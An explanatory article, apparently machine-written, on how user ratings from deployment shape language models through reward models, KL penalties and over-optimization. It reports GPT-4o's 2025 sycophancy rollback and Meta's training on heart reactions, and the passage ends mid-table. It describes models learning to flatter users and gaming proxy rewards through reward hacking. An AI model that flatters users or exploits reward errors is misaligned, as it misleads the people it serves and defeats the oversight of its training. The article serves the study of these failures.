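# How strongly user feedback from deployment shapes production language models

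## How user feedback reaches a model, and what optimization pressure means

A large language model assigns probabilities to possible responses to a prompt and then samples one of them. OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic run chatbots on such models, and firms like Cursor run assistants that write code. These companies can observe when a user clicks a thumbs-up, sends a heart, copies a paragraph, rephrases a question or closes the window. Deployment feedback is this kind of information from real users about a model's responses, and some companies train later versions of the model on it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), in April 2025 the company rolled back a GPT-4o update that it had trained partly on user ratings and that had begun to flatter users. The episode drew attention to the technical question of how much ratings from ordinary use can change a model,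 and whether they could change it enough to produce extreme behaviour.

### From a click to new weights

Feedback is explicit when a user deliberately judges a response, with a rating or an emoji reaction. It is implicit when the company infers the judgment from the user's behavior, such as continuing a chat or keeping a suggested edit. Explicit feedback is clearer but scarce, and frequent requests for it lower user satisfaction, according to earlier evidence cited in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026), a study of mouse and eye movements as substitutes for ratings. Implicit feedback is plentiful but hard to interpret. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, point out that clicks, copies and skips never show for certain that a user disliked a response. For example, someone who did not copy an answer may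 still have liked it.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta, 2025) gives the fullest public account of how a user's reaction leads to a retrained model. OpenAI has described the later stages of this process for ChatGPT. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her plan for a bakery is sound, gets a warm reply and clicks the thumbs-up.

When a user rates a response, the company logs the rating together with the conversation around it. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026, the company may train on consumer chats unless the user opts out, and it excludes business customers' data by default. Even if a user has opted out, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, according to its help centre. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar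 arrangement for commercial products. Anthropic stores the whole rated conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it.

Developers then clean and label the data. OpenAI takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data. At Meta, Han and colleagues labelled each response 1 if it had received a heart and 0 if it had not, so a response that got no reaction counted the same as one the user disliked. They also tried to filter out examples that would teach the model to avoid refusals, since users seldom give a refusal positive feedback even when it is right. The filter helped only marginally. They left most of those examples in and relied on a separate safety reward to offset them.

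The labelled examples then train a reward model, which predicts the score a new response would get. Han and colleagues started from the eight-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model and replaced its output layer with a classification layer. The reward model takes as input up to ten turns of conversation, the latest prompt and the response. Training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)], where y is the label and p is the predicted probability of a positive reaction. If the reward model gave the bakery reply a probability of 0.2, the thumbs-up would produce a loss of −ln 0.2, or about 1.6. Training would then raise p for that reply and, slightly, for similar replies, so one woman's click can affect other people's conversations.

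Users take no part in the next stage, reinforcement learning. The policy (the language model in training, seen as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt) generates responses, reward models score them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI combines reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, and says that the choice of signals and how heavily each counts shape the model's behaviour.

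In an invented example, a candid reply about the bakery scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.2 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.7 and 0.9. With weights of 0.9 on helpfulness and 0.1 on approval, the candid reply has the higher combined score, 0.74 to 0.72. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the flattering reply does, 0.74 to 0.68. A modest change in weighting can reverse the direction of training on a whole class of prompts, even if the ratings stay the same. Developers commonly add a KL penalty, which penalizes the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version that training started from.

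The resulting candidate model must pass a release gate, a check that a new version goes through before it reaches users. OpenAI runs automatic evaluations of mathematics, coding and chat, has experts converse with the model, and tests it for safety. It then runs an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with those of other users. Staff then decide whether to release it. OpenAI made five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in the model's first year, and each one gave users a new set of responses to rate.

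### Feedback that changes no weights

Much feedback never enters training. For example, a burst of thumbs-downs after a software change can lead engineers to a bug. Anthropic says it may use feedback to analyse its services, conduct research and study user behaviour, as well as to train models. A company's promise to "improve" its product with feedback is therefore weak evidence that it trains on ratings. OpenAI does train ChatGPT on them, since it wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it teaches its models with thumbs-up and thumbs-down signals.

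Feedback can also shape a model less directly, when a company uses it to choose between finished versions. If a company tests four candidates and ships the one that gets the most thumbs-ups, the ratings determine which weights the public gets without changing any of them. Han and colleagues also propose using their reward model this way, to block releases that would lower the rate of hearts. A single choice of this kind exerts only weak optimization pressure, because picking one of four options provides at most two bits of information and can only favour behaviour that some candidate already shows. But if the company builds each version on the last winner, repeated choices become a slow form of the same optimization.

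### Three quantities behind "pressure"

Optimization pressure is how far a training or selection process moves a model's behaviour toward whatever scores well on a given signal. The signal is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developer wants. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines this pressure formally for small simulated worlds. In one of its two training methods, the objective is the reward plus a bonus, of strength α, for keeping choices random. The paper defines the pressure as λ = e^(−α). When α is large, behaviour stays close to random and λ is close to 0. As α approaches 0, the objective approaches the reward alone and λ approaches 1.

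No single setting in chatbot training controls how strongly user feedback shapes the model. People who argue about the strength of its influence often conflate three things: how much information the feedback contains, how strongly training optimizes for the resulting reward, and how the effects of that optimization accumulate over successive releases.

The amount of information in user feedback is the easiest quantity to bound. A yes-or-no rating carries at most one bit, and much less when one of the answers is rare. If one message in a thousand gets a positive reaction, the average message yields about 0.011 bits, and a hundred million messages yield roughly 1.1 million. *LoRA Without Regret*, a study of low-compute methods for retraining models by the AI company Thinking Machines, puts a successful reinforcement-learning run on mathematics at 320,000 bits, based on about 10,000 problems,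 32 attempts at each, and one bit per attempt. Training an add-on of some three million parameters on an eight-billion-parameter model was enough to match full retraining. Counted the same way, the figure is 5.3 million bits for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. So the ratings of a very large service are not obviously too few, though a mathematics checker is nearly always right and a user's reaction may have little to do with the quality of the answer.

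A small amount of information can also produce a large change. One bit, such as the fact that users prefer the warmer of two tones, would be enough to change the tone of every reply. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that reinforcement learning is fast because every bit of reward is relevant to the task, while most of the far greater number of bits supplied by ordinary text prediction are not. The essay restricts this claim to changes close to what the base model can already do. It also assumes that the reward captures exactly what the developer wants, so for user ratings the argument supports fast change but not necessarily improvement.

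The force of the optimizer is a separate matter because, once a reward model exists, training can consult it as often as the developer likes. The same 100,000 ratings can feed a short, gentle run or a long one that exploits every error in the reward model's predictions. To measure how far a run has gone, researchers usually compute the KL divergence between the trained policy π and the reference model ρ:

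KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)], summed over all responses y.

Take a prompt with only two possible responses. The reference model gives the candid one 90% of the time and the flattering one 10%, and after training the split is 50/50. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats. (A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits, here 0.74.) If the two distributions are identical the result is zero. Other starting points and shifts give these values:

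| Share of flattering responses before training | Share after training | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 0.51 nats |
| 10% | 90% | 1.76 nats |
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.37 nats |
| 0.1% | 100% | 6.91 nats |

A hundredfold rise in a rare behaviour (the third row) produces a smaller KL divergence than a fivefold rise in a fairly common one. Averaging over prompts can hide even more. If a behaviour went from 0.1% to 100% on one prompt in a hundred and the model stayed the same everywhere else, the average divergence would be only 0.07 nats. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) warn in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that a very small but well-aimed change could alter behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, while other changes raise the divergence without affecting the reward at all. They also advise against using KL divergence to compare different optimization methods.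 It is a decent measure of how far a single method has moved a model, but a poor guide to what has changed.

Changes from user feedback can accumulate when each release starts from the previous one. In analysing repeated rounds of feedback and retraining, Gao and colleagues assume that the square root of the KL divergence adds up across rounds. Ten rounds of 0.5 nats each would then leave the model 50 nats from where it began, compared with 5 if the divergences themselves were added. They based this assumption on how divergence grew within single training runs and did not test it over several. It presumably fits best when every round changes the model in the same direction, since changes in different directions partly cancel. A company that starts each release from the original base model avoids this accumulation, although ratings collected on the drifted versions may reintroduce some of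 the drift. If it instead measures its KL penalty from the latest release, the penalty limits the change in each round but not the total.

### Edge instantiation and three tests of extreme behaviour

Theoretical reasons to expect strange results from strong optimization predate modern chatbots. In *Edge instantiation*, a wiki page last edited in March 2016, Yudkowsky hypothesized that for most goals one might formalize or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the space of solutions, and that people would regard it as a "weird extreme". His example is a machine with the goal of making humans smile, trained on pictures of smiling faces. Its best strategy is to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. This happens because maximizing the number of smiles requires making each one as small as possible, not because the machine misreads a vague instruction. Yudkowsky cites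 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who observed that maximizing some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values.

Yudkowsky argues that prohibiting one bad extreme usually just moves the maximum to another, and that one strongly optimizing stage can cause this problem even if the system's other stages are moderate. He also calls the problem "much less severe" for systems that are not advanced agents. This qualification matters for chatbots that learn from ratings, because their training samples responses that the model already gives with some probability and makes some of them more or less likely. It does not search all possible texts for the one with the highest score, so an extreme response that the model almost never samples has little chance of being rewarded.

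How far real products move toward such an edge is an empirical question, and answering it requires a stricter standard than user complaints. A behaviour is extreme if it passes three tests, for novelty, the real goal and harm.

A behaviour passes the novelty test if it was rare or absent in the earlier model on the kind of prompt where it now appears. If a chatbot used exclamation marks in a fifth of its replies and now uses them in a third, the behaviour fails the test because it was already common.

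The test of the real goal is met only when the proxy rises while the goal it stands for falls. Goodhart's law predicts this outcome, called over-optimization, when a measure becomes a target. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) separates a weak regime, in which further optimizing the proxy is useless, from a strong one, in which it lowers the real goal. Only the strong regime meets the test. Which regime applies depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors compared with how often responses are outstanding. Karwowski and colleagues found a drop in the real goal in 19.3% of their experiments, so it is common but not inevitable. Those experiments used small grids, trees and random networks of states, so the figure doesn't estimate how often this happens in language models.

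The harm test requires seriously damaging behavior, such as giving advice that endangers someone's health or encouraging a delusion. A chatbot that ended every reply with a compliment might pass the other two tests but be merely annoying. Many of the disputed cases pass one or two tests, and reporting which tests they pass is more informative than broadening "extreme" to include them.

### Weak push or strong push

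People who expect deployment feedback to have little effect point first to how few ratings arrive and how poor they are. About one message in a thousand on Meta's chatbot receives a heart. Users who rate also differ from those who don't. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites one deployed system whose quality was put at 34% by raw feedback and 83% after correction. Implicit signals are noisy as well. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) reports that using what people wrote after an unsatisfactory answer, in two collections of real chats, helped on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones. Any remaining signal then competes with rewards for correctness and safety. OpenAI's major updates to GPT-4o came months apart on average, and the newsletter Interconnects estimates that each candidate was checked against hundreds of signals.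 On this view, feedback can shift a model's manner, but staff will usually notice more serious effects before release or soon after.

The opposing view accepts nearly all of these facts but draws a different conclusion. If users react to one message in a thousand, a hundred million messages produce 100,000 reactions, and a reward model generalizes from those to every prompt. Random errors average out at that scale, but if the people who rate tend to prefer flattery, more data only reinforces that bias in the reward model. Implicit signals make feedback less scarce, since almost every session on a computer produces mouse movements. Wang and colleagues report that a reward model trained on implicit feedback, with a correction for selection bias, improved reinforcement learning in benchmark tests. Release checks catch only what someone thought to measure, and a series of small updates, each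 approved separately, could add up to a change that the same reviewers would have rejected if they had seen it all at once. The effect of user feedback therefore depends largely on whether the errors in users' ratings lean in the same direction and, if they do, whether the other rewards and the reviewers correct for them enough.

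## Experiments on over-optimization and the KL penalty

To find when optimizing a reward model starts to do harm, researchers need to know the true quality of each response as well as the predicted quality. Real users can't judge the huge number of responses a training run produces, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human raters.

### The gold-reward experiments

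The researchers treated the score from this six-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the true quality of a response. They used the model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring one as preferred. They kept a tenth of the pairs for validation and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, against each proxy and tracked the gold score. The proxy corresponds to a reward model trained on user ratings, and the gold score corresponds to what the raters would think of each new response.

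They compared two ways of optimizing. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses, keeps the one with the highest proxy score and leaves the model's weights alone. Reinforcement learning changes the weights, here with a standard algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO). With both methods, the gold score rose at first and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, these curves fit the gold score R:

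- Best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)
- Reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·ln d)

The constant a sets the initial rate of improvement, and b sets how quickly the proxy's errors cancel it. In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting level at d = a/b, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the ratio is e², or about 7.4. Both curves are flat near the top, so slightly overshooting the peak lowers the gold score only a little. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000 (about 6 nats) and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10 nats).

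Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy score is the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for high scores partly selects for noise, so the real gain is smaller than the predicted one. It is half as large if the variances are equal, but it stays positive. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses that differ from anything in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy would learn to reward length, and the policy would go on to write answers so long that their length made them worse. The researchers had seen this happen in other experiments. A reward model trained on user ratings could over-reward warmth in the same way.

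Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and later. More data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons, below which proxies of every size were barely better than chance. A service with 100,000 reactions is far above that threshold, if a reaction is even roughly as informative as a comparison. Quadrupling the amount of data improved the gold score substantially, but going over the same data four times did not improve it. The size of the policy mattered less. A six-billion-parameter policy started from a higher score and gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

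The gold score at a given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty. Gao and colleagues ran most of their reinforcement-learning experiments without the penalty and varied its strength in a separate set. The penalty acted like early stopping, making the run settle sooner. It also widened the gap between proxy and gold scores, because the policy reached a higher proxy score at the same divergence. The researchers warn that their findings on the penalty may be sensitive to their training settings. If the findings hold, a developer who knew when to stop a run could get the same protection without the penalty.

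In these experiments, the gold model's labels were correct by definition, so the measured harm came only from the proxy's failure to predict them. This limitation matters a great deal for user feedback, because if users click thumbs-up on a flattering answer that is bad for them, a perfect model of their clicks would still reward flattery. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this further source of over-optimization but did not measure it.

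### Extensions and revisions up to 2026

The reinforcement-learning curve also describes methods without a separate reward model, such as direct preference optimization, which trains the policy directly on preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 to judge quality and found that the curve fitted win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length was only one of the features training could exploit.

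Gao and colleagues did not find a clean formula for the effect of data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theoretical model, the largest possible gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(ln M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the maximum divergence that training may use. They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula fitted well, although ln M without the square root fitted about as well for the smallest proxy. The data clearly ruled out growth proportional to M or √M.

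Because of the logarithm, going from 100,000 comparisons to 100 million would raise the theoretical ceiling on improvement by only about a quarter. The useful KL budget would also grow slowly. In the simplest version of the model, in which every comparison is relevant to every prompt, it would rise from about 11.5 nats to 18.4. If only 1% of possible responses are relevant to a given prompt, the budget for 100,000 comparisons falls to about 6.9 nats. A company with vast amounts of feedback can therefore optimize somewhat harder than one with little, but not in proportion to the amount of feedback.

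Aouad and colleagues also added random noise that reversed about a third of the labels, and the trend persisted. This supports the view that careless clicking averages out. They did not test errors biased in one direction, and they selected or reweighted responses from a fixed pool instead of training policies.

Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that a reward model's accuracy on held-out examples shows how well it will withstand optimization, but later work has cast doubt on this. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a reward model needs to be accurate among the best responses, which the policy moves toward during training. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes a case in which reward models that reason before scoring did better on validation tests than those that score immediately, but their advantage shrank and often reversed once a policy was trained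 against them. A reward model could therefore predict thumbs-ups accurately on ordinary conversations and still be easy to exploit.

### How far a penalty lets a rare behaviour grow

With a KL penalty of strength β, training on a single prompt maximizes

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [π(y) / ρ(y)],

where r(y) is the reward for response y and, as before, π is the policy and ρ the reference model. Setting the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero, with the condition that the probabilities sum to one, gives r(y) − β ln [π(y)/ρ(y)] = constant. Solving for π gives the optimum:

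π*(y) = ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of ρ(y) exp(r(y)/β) over all responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Each response keeps its original probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.

For a behaviour that earns a reward of 1 when everything else earns 0, the formula simplifies. Training multiplies the odds of the behaviour, p/(1 − p), by e^(1/β). *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a study of image generators, uses this result to show that no probability can rise by more than that factor. The limit is tight or very loose depending on β:

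| Penalty β | Odds multiplied by | A 0.1% behaviour becomes | A one-in-a-million behaviour becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 0.00027% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.04 | 72 billion | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical value of β when an automatic checker provides the reward, for example by checking mathematical answers, and describes β = 1 as far above common practice. At 0.04, the penalty would hardly restrain a behaviour that earned the full reward.

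User approval is usually only one part of the reward, though. If it has a weight of 0.1, a response that users love and that is otherwise average scores only 0.1 higher than other responses. With β = 0.04, its odds rise by a factor of e^2.5, or 12, which takes a 0.1% behaviour to 1.2%. Doubling the weight to 0.2 squares that factor to 148 and takes the behaviour to 13%. A safety reward that subtracted the same amount for that response would cancel the effect.

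These figures describe the end point of ideal training, and actual runs may stop well short of it. For example, a run of 500 steps with 64 responses per step samples 32,000 responses, so it would probably never produce, and therefore never reward, a one-in-a-million behaviour. A 0.1% behaviour would appear about 32 times. The formula gives zero probability to any response that the reference model could never produce. However, a neural network generalizes, so rewarding a mild form of a behaviour may make a stronger form likely enough to be sampled later in the run.

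Best-of-n sampling is easier to bound. Rank all possible responses by proxy score and let u be a response's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, but the best of n draws has density n·u^(n−1). Its KL divergence from the original model is the average of ln(n·u^(n−1)) under that density. Since the average of ln u is −1/n, this comes to

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n.

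For n = 4, the formula gives 1.39 − 0.75, or about 0.64 nats. This is an upper bound, because ties between responses make the true value smaller. Best-of-n sampling also can't make any response more than n times as likely, so with n = 4, a behaviour that appears in 0.1% of responses can rise to at most 0.4%. Reinforcement learning has no such fixed limit, because each step starts from the policy that the last step produced. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty, the KL divergence in reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

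### Small averages and large local changes

Averaging KL divergence over prompts can hide a complete change in the model's behavior on a few of them. Suppose a model encourages a dangerous plan in 0.67% of its responses to a certain kind of prompt, and training raises that to nearly 100%. The divergence on those prompts is about ln(1/0.0067), or 5 nats. If they make up 2% of all prompts and nothing else changes, the average is 0.1 nats, less than a sixth of the bound for best-of-4 sampling.

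The penalty does not protect a small group either. With β = 0.04, it subtracts 5 × 0.04 = 0.2 units of reward on each affected prompt, so training still favours the change if the reward model scores the new behaviour more than 0.2 higher than the old one. The rarity of the prompts makes no difference, because averaging over all prompts divides the gain and the penalty by the same factor of fifty. A fixed KL budget has a similar weakness. Aouad and colleagues define theirs as an average over prompts, which lets training concentrate nearly all of the permitted change on the prompts where it raises reward the most.

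This can happen only if the model can recognize the affected prompts and the reward model scores the behaviour highly on them. A later experiment with a simulated 2% minority tests whether it happens in practice. Computing the divergence separately for different groups of prompts would reveal the shift, but only if someone had defined the right group.

### When errors have heavy tails

A model can earn a very high false reward even when its KL divergence from the original model is close to zero. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) treat the proxy reward U as the sum of the true value V and an error X. Whether this happens depends on how often X is very large. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential as t grows, and light-tailed otherwise.

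In their central proof, the policy moves a little probability to responses with huge reward errors. For example, if a heavy-tailed error exceeds t with probability 1/t³ and retraining raises that probability to 1/t, the expected reward rises by about 1.5 whatever the value of t. The KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows, from 0.08 nats at t = 100 to 0.013 at t = 1,000 and 0.0017 at t = 10,000. By making the errors larger and rarer, the policy can therefore gain any amount of reward with almost no KL divergence, while the true quality of its responses stays the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

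If the error instead exceeds t with probability e^(−t), which is light-tailed, the same manoeuvre raises the reward by about 1 and adds 0.94 nats of KL divergence for t = 100 and 0.99 for t = 1,000. The reward therefore can't rise far without a large KL divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true value are both light-tailed and independent of each other, and the true value has no upper limit, then gradually loosening the penalty makes the true value grow without bound.

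Independence requires more than an error that averages zero at every level of quality. In the paper's example, the error meets that weaker condition but is large only for middling responses. The highest proxy scores then go to middling responses with large positive errors, and strong selection picks those. User ratings probably break independence in a more harmful way, because the same flattery that raises an answer's rating can make it less accurate.

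Kwa and colleagues tested whether the rewards from two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha, are heavy-tailed or light-tailed. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used Starling to score another 16,000 sequences generated by a Llama chat model. The rewards looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, for Pythia on random text and for Starling on the Llama text. Starling's results on random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that Starling would score exceptionally highly. Giving the best sequence they found as 1% of responses would have added 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by less than 0.03.

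This is reassuring about these two models, but the tests measured the tails of the reward rather than those of the error, which nobody can observe directly, and no search can cover all possible texts. Light tails also don't explain the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues observed. Kwa and colleagues think the error and the true value were probably not independent in those experiments, though they say OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors. They conclude that the KL penalty alone cannot explain the success of training on human feedback.

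For ratings, heavy-tailed errors in the reward are probably the lesser danger. The reward model that Meta trained on heart reactions outputs a probability between 0 and 1. If training uses that probability as the reward, its error is bounded, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward rules out catastrophic Goodhart. But a policy can still steadily increase a behaviour that users reward and that harms them.

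### Refreshing the reward model

A developer can also respond to over-optimization by collecting feedback on the new policy's responses and using it to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated that if a run covers a total distance d, and updates to the reward model divide the run into k equal stages, the final gold score should rise by b·d·ln k. Because of the logarithm, going from one stage to two helps as much as going from four to eight.

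*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of this process on a small policy of 410 million parameters, again with a larger reward model in place of people. Over-optimization decreased from round to round, but for most methods the gains diminished after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. Reward models trained on the feedback from all rounds did much better than those trained on the latest round alone. Starting each round from the original policy was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early over-optimization.

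In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) repeated the idea with more capable models. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, to write short stories and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan research experiments. Stronger Claude models acted as the experts, writing critiques and giving scores out of 100. Training directly on the expert scores improved the stories by 39 points and the plans by 18. When a copy of the weaker model graded the work instead, the expert score rose and then began to fall within a few hundred training steps. This approach achieved 8% of the possible improvement for the stories and 39% for the plans.

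Periodically retraining the story grader on the experts' full written judgments closed most of the gap. Starting with 20,000 judgments and adding 10,000 every 800 steps recovered the entire improvement with a third as many expert judgments as direct training needed. Smaller amounts of feedback recovered about 80%. Updating only the grader's instructions worked less well, and updates after the first helped little. Ye and Benton also found that over-optimization was hard to reverse, in line with the results of Wolf and colleagues.

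Results were worst when the story grader learned only from the experts' numerical scores, the condition closest to deployment feedback. Over-optimization then set in within 200 steps after every refresh, even with the larger amount of data. A thumbs-up carries less information than a score out of 100, and most users don't explain their ratings, so frequent refreshing with ratings alone may allow only short stretches of useful training. The study covers two tasks with one or two runs per method, so the exact number of steps may not hold in other settings.

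### Whether current training uses a penalty

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a KL penalty as a typical part of reinforcement learning from human feedback. Implementations usually estimate it for each token as β times the difference between the token's log-probabilities under the policy and the reference model. But Ye and Benton used no penalty for Qwen3-8B, and the main experiments in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?* (2026), which trained models on puzzles with an automatic checker, didn't use one either. The penalty seems easier to omit when a checker is hard to fool, a safeguard that user ratings lack.

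A KL penalty may constrain the model very little. Wolf and colleagues set β to 0.0001, so a shift of 5 nats lowers the reward by only 0.0005 units. All of these recipes come from research, and companies may use different ones for their commercial chatbots.

Ye and Benton's runs show some of what can happen without a KL penalty. They limited the size of each update with a low learning rate and a cap on how much a single step could change the policy. In one run, the stories still became extremely long around step 700 and the model began switching languages. Even when they trained directly on the expert scores, training beyond roughly 100,000 samples made the output collapse into a narrow range. The failure at step 700 meets the novelty test, and it meets the real-goal test because the expert score dropped sharply, but it doesn't meet the harm test. These results describe behaviour, so they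 can't be converted into nats and placed on the curves from 2022.

The penalty's effect also depends on the reference model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that periodically replacing the reference with the current policy gave better results than weakening the penalty. If the reward model stays the same and each stage of training between replacements reaches its optimum, i stages with penalty strength β produce the same policy as one stage with strength β/i. At β = 1, each of ten stages would multiply the odds of a fully rewarded behaviour by 2.7, and all ten together would multiply them by about 22,000. A company that measures its penalty from its latest release also replaces the reference with each release, though its reward model would normally change between releases too.

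## Meta's training on heart reactions: a signal on one message in a thousand

Meta's 2025 study used feedback from people, whereas the experiments on over-optimization used large reward models in their place. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can press and hold a response to add a heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction. Han and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model to earn more hearts, then gave different versions of it to randomly chosen users and counted the hearts each version received.

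### The signal and its reward model

About 0.1% of the chatbot's messages get a heart. Ratings are scarce elsewhere too. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), a study of a coding assistant called Cider Chat, found a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 0.6% of turns. Han and colleagues also considered thumbs, but preferred hearts because they were plentiful enough at Meta's scale, easy to interpret and more closely correlated with users coming back. If the share of messages a user hearted on the first day was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up.

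These are correlations, and a friendly user may both send hearts and return for unrelated reasons. Even taken at face value, they imply only a small effect: the most heavily trained version raised the heart rate by 0.028 percentage points, which would improve the odds of a user returning by about 0.02%.

Han and colleagues trained the reward model on one million examples, 100,000 of which had received a heart. They over-represented hearts because a random million messages would have contained only about 1,000. As a result, the model's output is useful for comparing responses but overstates the chance that a response will receive a heart.

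Users also give hearts to single responses, whereas reward models usually learn from two responses to the same prompt. Without a matched pair, it is harder to tell whether a user liked the response or just the topic. To test how much this matters, Han and colleagues randomly discarded one response from every pair in a public Anthropic dataset. The reward model trained on the remaining responses was about 3% less accurate at picking the preferred response, and the gap became marginal above 100,000 examples.

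On 5,000 later conversations, the finished reward model had an AUROC of 0.85, meaning that it scored a response that got a heart above one that didn't 85% of the time. Its scores were only weakly correlated with length (0.10). It was poor at separating true answers from false ones, so Han and colleagues expected it to improve only tone and style.

Meta then tested whether the reward model's scores could predict how changes to the chatbot would affect heart reactions. For ten earlier versions, it compared the average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts with the change in the rate of heart reactions during live A/B tests. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the usual 95% confidence interval is about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship is strong even at the low end. But Meta had not trained any of those versions to earn hearts. The correlation therefore supports using the reward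 model to compare ordinary updates, but provides little evidence about how reliable the scores remain once a chatbot is trained to maximize them.

### Five million scores from 100,000 hearts

Training combined three tasks, each with its own prompts and reward model. The helpfulness task used instructions and reasoning problems, the safety task used adversarial prompts, and the Love task used prompts from the live chatbot. Helpfulness had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3 in every run. Love had a weight of 0 in the baseline run, 0.1 in the "moderate" run and 0.3 in the "aggressive" run, so it made up about 9% of the total weight in the moderate run and 23% in the aggressive run.

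The training algorithm was a variant of one Meta had published the year before in *The Perfect Blend* (Xu, Helenowski and colleagues, 2024). In the original, the current model writes several responses to each prompt. The algorithm discards responses that fail checks such as factual accuracy, as well as those whose probability has risen too far above what it was under the starting model. It then trains the model to imitate the highest-scoring response that remains, giving more weight to higher scores. Han and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt and used a KL penalty. Each run took on the order of 10,000 steps, with 128 prompts per step, and used 256 Nvidia H100 chips for one to two days.

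Meta's 100,000 hearts represent about 100 million messages. During a run, the policy generated 10,000 × 128 × 4 responses, or about 5.1 million, and three reward models split the scoring. Han and colleagues don't give the share that came from Love prompts. If it was a third, the heart model scored about 1.7 million responses, or 17 for every heart in its training data. No user had seen any of these responses. Another day or two of computing would double the number of scores without any new hearts.

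The comparison between versions supports the same conclusion without any assumption about the split. All three came from the same starting model, and the two trained for hearts used the same reward model, built from 100,000 hearts. Those two behaved differently because the weights differed, so the number of ratings did not determine how strongly training favoured hearts.

### What changed in the chatbot

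Each version answered at least one million prompts in the live test. The main results were:

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average score from the heart model | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Live heart rate, compared with baseline | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on adversarial prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
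| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

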